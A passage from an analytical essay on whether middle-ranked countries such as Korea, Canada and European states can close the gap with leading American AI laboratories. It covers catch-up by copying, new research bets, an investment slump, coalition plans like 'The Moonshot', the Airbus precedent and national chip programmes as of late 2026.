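A simpler version with constant speeds shows what happens if the leader stops when it is 100 points ahead. Each month, the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research, and copying closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap. It gains about 16.7 points in the first month. At that pace it would catch up in six months, but it actually takes 12 because copying yields less as the gap shrinks. When the gap is down to 10 points, copying adds only 1.3 points a month, and the follower depends mainly on its own slow research.

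If the leader slows down without stopping, the gap moves towards

(leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) / share of the gap closed by copying

If the leader keeps gaining 16.7 points a month, the formula gives a gap of 100 points, so the gap stays the same. If the leader slows to 5 points a month, the gap shrinks to about 12 points and stays there. If the leader slows to 2 points a month, the formula gives a negative gap, meaning the follower overtakes the leader, in this case after about 18 months. However quickly the follower copies, it can overtake only if its own research adds more points a month than the leader gains.

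In the full model, a leader that normally puts half its compute into capability research could cut that share to just under 1 percent and stay ahead. Even a follower that overtakes the leader can lose the race, because it then has nobody to copy and must rely on its own research. In one of Gan's examples, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly carries on and passes it, but the leader restarts and reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6.

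The Korean frontier programme may do research at roughly the same speed as this follower. If OpenAI has 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and uses half of them to serve customers, Korea's 88,000 would be about a fortieth of the other half. By Gan's square-root rule, Korea would do research at about 16 percent of OpenAI's speed. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

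Gan chose the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 81 percent follows from those judgments, not from measurement. In the simpler version, with the same catch-up time, copying's share is 94 percent if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. The model also leaves out the possibility that the follower makes a major discovery by luck.

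A slowdown by the leader became more realistic in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, partly because followers would have less to copy. If American laboratories held back each model for another six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. A slowdown at only one company would help a middle-ranked country even less, because the other American laboratories could keep going.

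In Gan's model, a single leader learns nothing from the follower, even after falling behind. In practice, an American laboratory overtaken by a Korean or French one would study what had put its rival ahead and try it on many more chips, so the newcomer would probably lead for even less time than in the model.

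## Could a new kind of AI or an investment slump reopen the race?

If a middle-ranked country found a better method, two events could make it harder for the American laboratories to copy it on a larger scale. A new kind of AI might make their chips and experience less useful, or an investment slump might leave them with less money to spend.

### Canada and deep learning

Canada led the way to deep learning, the current kind of AI. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are programs loosely inspired by the brain and made of many layers of simple units. All the leading language models use it, but for decades most AI researchers doubted it would ever work well.

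Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist, moved from the United States to the University of Toronto in 1987 and joined the first programme of CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. In 2004 he and several colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, persuaded CIFAR to fund a new programme on how brains and machines learn (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Some of its early members worked in the United States, including Yann LeCun in New York and Andrew Ng in California. The budget was small, about C$1 million a year according to zsjunai's *AI in Canada*. The same website also mentions C$10 million, which may be the total for ten years.

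Larger centres mostly worked on other methods. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began building ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes her as recalling that other researchers were using completely different approaches "with a tiny bit of data".

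ImageNet became the basis of a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program got a photograph right if the correct category was among its five guesses. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network later known as AlexNet. It was wrong 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, from Tokyo. Krizhevsky had trained it in less than a week on two Nvidia gaming chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took about 5 × 10^17 operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is about 200 million times that.

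Hinton and his students then formed DNNresearch, a company with three employees and no product. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind bid for it. Google bought it for a reported $44 million, in 2013 according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

Canada could not keep its lead in systems because American companies had what they needed to use the new method. The Toronto team published its results, so others could reproduce them. The next improvements needed more chips and data, which the American companies already had, and Google could use each improvement at once in products such as photo search. No Canadian company could compete. The best-known technology firm, the maker of the BlackBerry, was losing the smartphone market at the time. Krizhevsky and Sutskever went to work for Google in California, and Sutskever later helped found OpenAI.

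The Canadian government announced a national AI strategy in 2017, with C$125 million, mainly for research and training. By then the American companies were far ahead, but Canada kept a strong research community, including Bengio and, part-time, Hinton.

### Today's bets

LeCun left Meta in November 2025, after 12 years, to found AMI Labs in Paris. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that investors put in $1.03 billion and valued the company at $3.5 billion before it had a product or any research results of its own. The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and the French public investment bank Bpifrance, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In March 2026 AMI had about a dozen researchers and planned to have 50 within six months.

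AMI is developing world models, which learn to predict what will happen in a physical setting. A program that tried to predict every pixel in a video would waste effort on details that nobody can foresee. LeCun's method, called JEPA, first turns each scene into a much shorter list of numbers, then learns to predict the numbers for the next scene. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs to predict where a bouncing ball will go but not its exact texture. A machine with a good world model could try out several actions in it and choose the one with the best predicted result.

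The results so far are modest. In December 2025 LeCun and several engineers who later joined AMI published a model that understands images and text. It had 1.6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the best 2-billion-parameter models. It also needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, the steps that turn its internal predictions into words. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 people close to LeCun published a theoretical case for the method and evidence that current models are still brittle. Begeek's *World models* (2026) found in September that the leading companies in this field still wouldn't say what they planned to sell, possibly because they feared competitors would copy them.

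David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. Its investors include Nvidia, Google and two British public bodies (the British Business Bank and the Sovereign AI Fund), according to NL-Aid's *Google DeepMind-expert ontwikkelt zelflerende AI*.

Silver thinks language models are limited because they learn from what people already know. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes his alternative, a system that learns by trial and error, partly inside simulations, and never stops learning. His earlier program AlphaZero mastered Go this way without studying any human games. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but in science or business a program may have to wait months to find out whether it has succeeded,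 and people may disagree about the answer. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reported in September that four of the six people who joined Silver's startup as "cofounders" came from his old employer.

Public programmes of this type are smaller or less advanced. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative, backed by 30 leading researchers, to look for breakthroughs with public and private money. Britain's research agency ARIA is spending £42 million on new hardware that could make AI computing a thousand times cheaper.

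### Would the results come too late?

*Capability club*, a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), argues for such bets. It says that the current approach may soon reach its limits and that middle powers should look for alternatives, for instance in AI for robots. Even if the current approach keeps working, the research might produce better algorithms and make frontier AI cheaper to develop. ECFR concedes that a new method would probably still work better at larger scale, so its inventors would eventually need a lot of computing power.

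In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) calls both AMI and LawZero long shots. LawZero is a non-profit laboratory that Bengio founded in Montreal to develop safer AI. Leicht thinks Europe's subsidies for speculative research would produce results only after the United States had deployed superintelligence. If a better method exists, he thinks a leading laboratory with plenty of chips and talent would probably find it first. He still accepts such bets as part of a larger portfolio.

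Canada's experience supports his point about time, since AlexNet came eight years after CIFAR's 2004 programme began and 25 years after Hinton arrived. A middle-ranked country's chances depend on how long the race stays open. Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers have a 5 percent chance each year of finding a better method, and that one such discovery in five happens in a middle-ranked country. The chance that a middle-ranked country makes the discovery in time is then about 8 percent if the race stays open for ten years, and about 3 percent if it ends in three. Even 3 percent might justify a modest investment such as Ineffable's $1.1 billion, which is less than a third of the $3.5 billion budget of Korea's frontier programme.

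Canada's experience supports Leicht's other point less. Large companies with plenty of computers did not discover that deep learning worked so well, though they took over the method within months. They are now much more interested in AI research than they were in 2012, so a repeat is less likely.

### The four conditions for leapfrogging

In the 1993 model of leapfrogging, a follower overtakes the leader only if four conditions hold. Wages must be higher in the leading country. The new method must at first look worse than the old one to experienced producers, their experience must be of little help in using it, and it must eventually become much better than the old one.

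American AI companies do pay much higher wages. Leicht estimates that hiring a senior researcher away from one would cost $5–8 million a year. But labour is the only cost in the model, and AI companies also spend heavily on chips, which are no cheaper in Paris than in California. In the model, a follower whose wages are two-thirds of the leader's can compete using a method that is only two-thirds as productive. Suppose instead that wages are a fifth of total costs and everything else costs the same in both countries. The follower's costs are then only 6.7 percent lower, so cheaper labour alone would make its new method competitive only if that method were at least 93 percent as productive as the old one.

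The leaders have another reason to avoid speculative work, because they could use every chip it takes to serve paying customers. According to The Decoder, Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, says a commercial company like OpenAI can no longer do this kind of fundamental research.

The second condition probably holds for the largest laboratories. Language models bring in a lot of money and are still improving, while world models have barely reached the market. Silver felt that his work at DeepMind had remained niche. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun still thought language models were a dead end in July 2026, but most of his former competitors have not followed him.

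Even so, American companies and investors are backing the alternatives too. Google and Nvidia each bought a stake in Ineffable, which is a cheap way to follow a method that might replace their own. American investors are also funding similar companies at home. Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $6 billion to develop AI that learns from much less data, according to UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation*. Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs raised a similar amount for world models. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes an American researcher who turned to AI for the physical world after eight years of studying language models. If OpenAI and Google missed the next method, another American company could easily profit from it instead.

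The third condition looks the weakest. Ineffable plans to train its systems on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, rented from Google (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). The leading laboratories are buying the same chips. Their money can pay for any method, and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together would be useful for most methods. Reinforcement learning, Silver's speciality, is already a large part of how the leaders train their models. The leaders' AI systems can also write code and run experiments for research on a new method. This resembles the switch to digital cameras, in which Japanese firms kept their lead because much of what they knew still applied.

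A method that ran best on quite different hardware would be more dangerous for the leaders. ORF Middle East's *The geopolitical implications of the looming AI bubble* recommends slowing innovations that might make existing equipment obsolete before it has paid for itself. A leading country that followed this advice would behave as the model predicts and give its challengers an opening. But the American companies compete with one another, so it is hard to see how anyone could hold them all back.

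Nobody knows whether the fourth condition holds. METR's evidence that progress has sped up counts against the idea that language models are at a dead end, but it concerns well-specified tasks and is of little use for judging progress in robots. The answer may also differ between fields. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj thinks AI may split into specialised models and hardware, which could make concentrating on the general frontier a serious mistake. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, physical and industrial AI is the most realistic opening for middle powers, though China is already strong in it. A French lead in AI for factories would be valuable, but American firms could still have the best general models.

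### If investment falls

An investment slump could also reopen the race. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, divides the AI race into three: to develop the best AI, to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it. The huge American spending on data centres mainly serves the first. If investors lost faith in that spending, companies might turn to cheaper open models, and competition would shift towards the other two. Countries that had built less would have fewer useless assets, and could buy computing power cheaply and hire laid-off engineers.

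An investment slump may have begun. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 10 percent in the week to 20 November 2026, its worst week since 2020, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026). *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains*, Fakti.bg's summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, puts Nvidia's shares 48 percent below their peak for the year and warns that companies may postpone data centres if they can't raise money. Croucher cites the European Central Bank's finding that most of the largest American cloud companies now spend more than their businesses bring in, so they increasingly depend on borrowing.

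But orders had not yet fallen along with share prices. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and part of the drop in its shares came from a crisis over its chief executive. Fortune reported that by 4 December Anthropic's shares were about 45 percent above the price the company had sold them for in November.

#### Buying in a downturn

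Samsung and POSCO bought equipment cheaply in downturns and later took the lead. A slump in AI could help Korea in the same way. Its frontier programme plans to spend 3.9 trillion won, most of its budget, on 10,000 chips. If prices halved, it could buy 20,000. A pause in the leaders' growth would help even more. If OpenAI quadrupled its computing power again in 2027, it would have more than 300 times as much as Korea's planned 10,000 chips would provide. If a slump kept OpenAI at its level of late 2026 while Korea bought at half price, OpenAI would have 40 times as much. Korea would still be far behind, whereas Samsung was spending more than its competitors when it took the lead.

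Second-hand chips would be less of a bargain than they seem. Bego points out that AI chips lose their value much faster than the cables left over from the internet boom of the 1990s. A country that bought 100,000 of Nvidia's old H100s would have about as much computing power as one with 11,400 new Rubins, but would pay much more for electricity.

The internet crash also shows that cheap equipment doesn't necessarily bring leadership. In 2005 the Indian group Tata bought a worldwide network of undersea cables for $130 million, a small fraction of what the American-run company Tyco had spent to build it. Tata became one of the largest owners of such cables, but the most successful internet companies of the following decade were mostly American and Chinese.

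A slump might even hurt the challengers more than the leaders. Samsung bought its discounted machines when it was a small producer of memory chips. Korea is now the largest producer, and AI data centres are among its best customers. Shares in Micron, an American competitor, had fallen 53 percent from their peak, according to Fakti.bg. ASML, Mistral's largest backer in 2025, also depends on chipmakers' spending. AMI and Ineffable have already raised money but have little or no income, so they would find it harder than Google to raise more.

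#### Would governments keep the leaders going?

Bego herself raises the main objection, that governments may come to see the leading companies as too important to fail. The Week's *The asymmetric fallout* (2026) similarly argues that the American armed forces' programmes to use AI in command systems and logistics would continue even if Nvidia's share price fell.

Military contracts are still far too small to replace private investment. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in all. That is about 0.1 percent of the $700 billion that large American companies would spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to one projection Bego cites. The government could not easily take over all that spending, which is more than two-thirds of the defence budget. But keeping one laboratory at the frontier would cost much less.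 OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly a twentieth of the defence budget, and Congress might well pay that if the alternative were a Chinese lead.

China would also be better placed than any middle-ranked country to benefit from an American slump. By one estimate in Bego's paper, the Chinese government provided about $56 billion of the $98 billion invested in AI there in 2025, so Chinese companies depend less on private investors. They also make the best open-weight models, which customers would turn to if they stopped paying for the most advanced ones. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that Chinese systems would become standard in much of the world after a crash. That forecast rests partly on a claim that language models had reached a plateau, which progress in 2026 has contradicted. But customers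 could still choose cheaper models while the best ones kept improving.

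## Could several countries do together what one cannot?

If middle-ranked countries can afford the present kind of AI together, they don't need to wait for a slump or a new kind. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea together produce roughly $35 trillion a year, more than the United States, so they could pay for a leading laboratory. Agreeing to build one and then staying together under pressure would be harder.

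### The Moonshot

The most explicit plan is *The Moonshot*, which Leicht published in June 2026, just after the US government cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models. It assumes that the best AI systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that allies can't rely on the United States to share them. A country that accepts both assumptions needs its own frontier model, whatever the price. Leicht came to this view reluctantly. Four months earlier, in *Import Imperatives*, Leicht had called it exceedingly unlikely that middle powers would build frontier AI.

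American laboratories raise money from private investors. Capital markets elsewhere are too small for that, so Leicht thinks governments would have to pay, and no government could pay alone. He also expects the United States to press the participants to stop, and only a group of countries could hope to resist that pressure.

His ideal group is the seven listed above. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first, because they depend on American security guarantees and still hope for good terms from Washington. That leaves the European Union, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation for the others to join. Europe would bring most of the money, Canada would bring researchers, and Canada and Australia have good sites for data centres. But the smaller group would lack Korea's memory chips, Japan's chip-making equipment and Britain's AI researchers.

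The member countries would set up a new company that works just like an American laboratory and pays enough to hire engineers away from one. Each government would appoint one person to deal with the company and would otherwise not interfere.

### What it would cost

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI, Leicht estimated that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He guessed that it would need 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips.

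At $125 billion a year, the project would take about 0.5 percent of the combined output of the European Union, Canada and Australia, or 0.35 percent if all seven took part. France alone would have to spend almost 4 percent of its output, well above its defence budget. Brookings expects five American companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, to make capital investments of more than $700 billion in 2026. The whole four-year project would cost about 70 percent of that one-year total. Those companies build data centres for many customers, though, and a single laboratory needs much less.

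Leicht's two figures are reasonably consistent. Three million Blackwell chips have about as much computing power as 6.9 million H100s. That much computing power would cost about $230 billion at the price Korea expects to pay for its newer chips. The rest of the budget could go on electricity, salaries, data and replacement chips.

It is also almost exactly what OpenAI may have at the end of 2026, if Epoch AI's forecast is right. But Leicht allows 18 to 24 months to build a large data centre, and if OpenAI quadrupled its computing power again in 2027, it would have four times as much as the coalition by the end of that year. He expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion for every six months that governments delay, because chips are getting scarcer and the laboratories are pulling ahead. By that estimate, it had reached $600 billion by December 2026.

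Delay also matters more than the cost of the site. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data-centre finances and found that an American data centre would lose less if its electricity price doubled than if it opened a year late. Chips and other computer equipment make up most of the cost, and they cost about the same everywhere. A coalition should therefore build wherever it can get permits and a grid connection fastest, even if its largest contributor wants the jobs elsewhere.

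Leicht admits that no finance ministry would see a business case for the project. He compares it to an aircraft carrier, which a government buys because it wants to have one. The coalition could still sell its model, especially to customers who worry that the US government might cut off their access to an American one.

A cheaper project might aim to stay a few months behind and give its models away. Leicht thinks this would fail. If the laboratory did all its own research, it would cost nearly as much as a frontier laboratory and always have a worse product. If it relied on copying, it would need continued access to the American models, which the members are afraid of losing. And if a few months' lead compounds into lasting power, staying a few months behind doesn't solve the problem.

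### Pressure and defection

The United States could refuse to sell the chips. It could also withhold AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. Engineers at the leading laboratories now rely on them. Leicht suggests buying access early, for instance 3,000 subscriptions for a billion euros, and using it to build a replacement. The fallback would be Chinese open-weight agents, which are worse. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence about Ukraine, and Leicht sees no clever AI policy that would prevent this.

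The coalition's best answer would be to use its position in the chip industry. It could promise to keep supplying the United States with ASML's machines in exchange for a share of the chips, and threaten to limit supplies otherwise. Leicht also thinks the Americans might not bother to intervene, because they would expect another European failure. That may be true, but the coalition would then have to persuade finance ministries that the project was promising while Washington still believed it was hopeless.

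Leicht worries most about members leaving. The United States could tempt one of them, such as Britain, with large data centres and an exemption from export controls. If each member had a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year (an invented figure), a coalition of three would have a 54 percent chance of keeping everyone for four years, and a coalition of seven only 24 percent. Each new member therefore brings money but also makes a departure more likely. Leicht proposes that every member pay its full share on the first day, with no way to get it back, so that a departure would hurt the project's reputation but not bankrupt it.

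Leicht writes that readers can treat *The Moonshot* as a plan or as proof that the idea is absurd. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects it not to happen. He prefers deals in which allies supply what American AI companies need and get access in return. He would support the idea if Washington blocked those deals and governments somehow found the will in time.

### The Airbus precedent

People who want countries to pool their efforts often cite Airbus, which Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* credits with breaking an American monopoly. France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to develop a large airliner, the A300. Britain left in 1969 because it doubted the aircraft would sell. The other two carried on and set up Airbus as a joint enterprise in December 1970. The A300 entered service in 1974 and sold badly for several years. Britain rejoined in 1979, when sales were improving.

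Airbus survived the loss of a founding member. But Britain left over money, not under pressure from a foreign government, and the British company Hawker Siddeley kept making the wings.

Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its creation. European governments had lent it money to launch new aircraft, to be repaid as the aircraft sold. In 2011 the World Trade Organization upheld American complaints about European support that the US government valued at $18 billion. (It also found that the United States had illegally subsidised Boeing.) Spread over four decades, the $18 billion comes to less than half a billion dollars a year, compared with $125 billion a year for Leicht's project. Adjusting for inflation would raise the Airbus figure, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

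The aircraft market also gave Airbus time that an AI project would not have. Airlines have bought versions of its A320 since 1988, so an aircraft that arrived three years late could still earn money for decades. An AI model can be overtaken within weeks, as Canada's best model was after leading the open models for about ten days.

The comparison is more encouraging in two other ways. Airbus competed with Boeing while relying on an American company, General Electric, for the engines in its first A300s, much as an AI coalition would rely on Nvidia. Airlines also liked having a second source of aircraft, and businesses that lost their AI models in June 2026 may feel the same way. However, the US government never treated a rival airliner as a danger to national security.

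Brookings compares Airbus with Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud computing. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering a product, along with capital and launch customers. Gaia-X was run by an association that wrote standards, with little money and nobody in charge of a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

### Sharing the cost of training

*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a paper from Oxford, is more optimistic than Leicht. It concludes that the computers Europe and its partners have or plan to build could probably train frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up would take much more investment.

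A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, explains why pooling suits AI. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, like writing a book, while the cost of running it grows with use, like printing copies. If ten countries split a $1 billion training run equally, each pays $100 million and can then run the model on its own machines for its own hospitals or ministries. Experiments also cost the same however many countries use the findings, so pooling suits them too.

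The article's evidence on resources is weaker. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But a French researcher employed in California counts towards the 87, so the figure is better read as the number who might be persuaded to go home. The article also counts machines such as Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 chips, but scientists in many other fields also want to use it. Training one model on computers in several countries is still a research topic, which the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are studying together.

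ECFR wants the European Union to start a club whose members would do research together, mainly on alternatives to today's methods. They would also share computers, so that Canada or Britain could pay to use the EU's planned AI gigafactories (very large data centres) and would open its own machines in return. The club would offer the results to poorer countries, which now have to choose between American and Chinese systems. ECFR advises leaving regulation until later, because Japan and India prefer light rules and might otherwise stay out.

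Such a club would be much easier to join than Leicht's project and, for the same reason, easier to leave. It would also spread its money over long-term research and many users, making it less likely to produce a frontier model soon.

### Aiming for something else

Brookings thinks no group of middle powers can match the United States or China across all of AI. It proposes that they together build enough capacity to keep a choice of suppliers, and concentrate on AI for industry. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so competing on price would be hopeless. But a government might refuse to let a Chinese system control its power grid or hospitals, however low its price, and Brookings wants the group's members to sell to one another in markets like these.

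The main tool for a group of countries is public purchasing. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If governments promised a fixed share of some of that spending to AI suppliers from member countries, the suppliers could borrow against the orders, much as Airbus could with its launch customers. This would need no new taxes, though trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers.

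The plan's aims are modest, but Brookings puts its cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, which is not far from Leicht's figure. Brookings acknowledges that the available European and national funds amount to tens of billions. Common European borrowing could fill part of the gap, but changes to the EU's long-term budget need the consent of every member state. The plan would be a safer investment than Leicht's, since a good control system for railways remains useful whoever has the best general model.

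Leicht and Ball advise middle-ranked countries to leave model-building to others and compete in adoption. A country that follows this advice has to secure access to foreign models, reorganise its public services around them, and hold some scarce part of the AI economy that it can tax. It also has to support its citizens if income moves from wages to the owners of capital, many of them abroad. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) takes a similar view, arguing that a model close to the best is good enough for most uses in factories, hospitals and shipping.

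Access to American models is the weak point of this strategy. Leicht's preferred remedy is for a country to let an American laboratory build a large data centre quickly, in return for the laboratory's promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. If Washington then tried to restrict sales, the laboratory would have a reason to lobby against the restrictions.

No country had made such a deal when Leicht described it in June 2026, and related ones had gone badly. The United States brought food safety standards into talks over a technology agreement with Britain, and OpenAI pulled back from a planned British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht also concedes that these contracts would mainly protect ordinary commercial access. If the American government had a serious security concern, its allies would also need to satisfy it on security.

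The competition economist Caffarra (2026) rejects the whole approach in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She thinks that tying European industry to American laboratories would let the laboratories capture more of it, and she doubts that frontier models are as central to the economy as Leicht believes.

### Four possible worlds

Much of this disagreement is about how AI will develop. Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment describe four possible worlds, which differ in how fast the frontier is moving and how far ahead of cheaper alternatives the best systems are (the frontier premium).

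Chokepoint World is, by definition, the one with fast progress and a large premium. The positions of the other three worlds here are inferred from their names.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If progress were slow and good models were cheap, the countries that gained most would be those that used AI best, as Leicht and Ball recommend doing. If progress were fast and the premium on the best models were small, everyone could get powerful AI, but governments and companies would have to reorganise very quickly to keep up. If progress were slow and the premium were large, the United States would probably ration its best models, and an ally would want to negotiate top-tier access.

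In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy. The leading laboratories block distillation and protect their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The United States then has the power and the motive to restrict access, so a middle power needs something the Americans can't easily do without.

Winter-Levy and co-authors favour chokepoints because these are valuable in nearly every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. ASML would earn billions even if every country could download an excellent model. Leicht's project is much riskier, because if the premium for a leading model is small, its members would spend $500 billion on something others could get almost free.

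They add that the two variables are linked and that the world may move from one box to another. In late 2026 it seems to be moving towards fast progress, at least if METR's evidence from Anthropic holds more widely. The premium is harder to judge. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind, but a short delay matters more when progress is fast. The difference in quality may also be large on long, difficult tasks.

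*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) instead sorts possible futures by how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to make them. In one of its four scenarios, models are interchangeable but very expensive to produce, like crude oil. A coalition could spend enough to become a supplier in that market, but its members could just as well buy from any other supplier.

### How strong are the chokepoints?

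ASML is the hardest chokepoint in the chip industry to replace, but it has given the Netherlands little influence so far. guywj argues that it has mainly attracted American pressure, because the United States can always retaliate in defence, finance or trade. If ASML stopped deliveries, the shortage would appear only gradually, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. The United States also has leverage over ASML, because ASML's machines contain American parts.

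guywj's remedy is to pool chokepoints. The Netherlands would contribute ASML, South Korea its memory chips, Japan its chip-making equipment, Canada and Norway their energy, Germany its industrial data and Britain its security expertise. The members would bargain together for access to American models. If that failed, they would already have the political structure for Leicht's project and would know whether it could hold. guywj grants that Washington could pick off the members one at a time, but the same is true of *The Moonshot*, which costs far more to try.

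This order is sensible, but if Leicht is right about the effect of delay, two years of unsuccessful bargaining would add $400 billion to the price of the laboratory. Brookings also warns against using supplies as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid.

### What governments had done by December 2026

Agreements between governments have so far been mostly statements of intent. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. Global News' *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S* lists its aims, including more secure computing infrastructure, but gives no sum of money. At the G7 summit in June, days after the cut-off, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer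 ties on AI*. The scheme would reduce those partners' dependence on the United States but not end it.

Most of the later agreements concern safety. In September, 20 countries and the European Union called for controls on frontier models, in a statement led by Norway and Finland. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain did not sign. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on security standards, information sharing and model testing, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). In November, six governments and ten companies endorsed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the governments as Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Call is voluntary, and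 none of these agreements commits anyone to build a model.

The money and machines are almost all in national programmes.

| Programme | Who pays | Planned size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | EU, member states and companies | Up to seven sites, about €30 billion | First sites around mid-2028 |
| Noetra (Japan) | 44 companies and organisations, with government backing | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips | Main models around 2028 and 2030 |
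| Korean frontier programme | Government and private partners | 10,000 Nvidia Rubin chips from the government | Work starts in March 2027 |
| Cohere (Canada) | Canadian government | C$1.6 billion investment | Announced in autumn 2026 |

The Global News article *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports the investment in Cohere, and Brookings describes the European and Japanese plans. Noetra is developing models for robots and factories, so it fits Brookings's strategy better than Leicht's.

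If the full €30 billion went on chips at the price Korea expects to pay, it would buy about 120,000. Together with the Japanese and Korean chips, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s, slightly more than Anthropic was using in December 2025 and about a fifth of what Leicht thinks a coalition needs. But each programme has its own users, and no agreement exists to combine the programmes.

The gigafactories are the only item on the list with a common budget. Governments are offering up to €10 billion for them, half the public money the European Union had hoped for in 2025. Roughly half of that €10 billion comes from Brussels, so the common budget is about €5 billion, a little over 1 percent of the cost of *The Moonshot*.

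Far more governments have joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which joined in June after France initially objected. Brookings cites an August Reuters report that the US State Department had drafted a letter to tell countries they can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. But the wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power laboratory, and most of the countries on Leicht's list have already joined Pax Silica.
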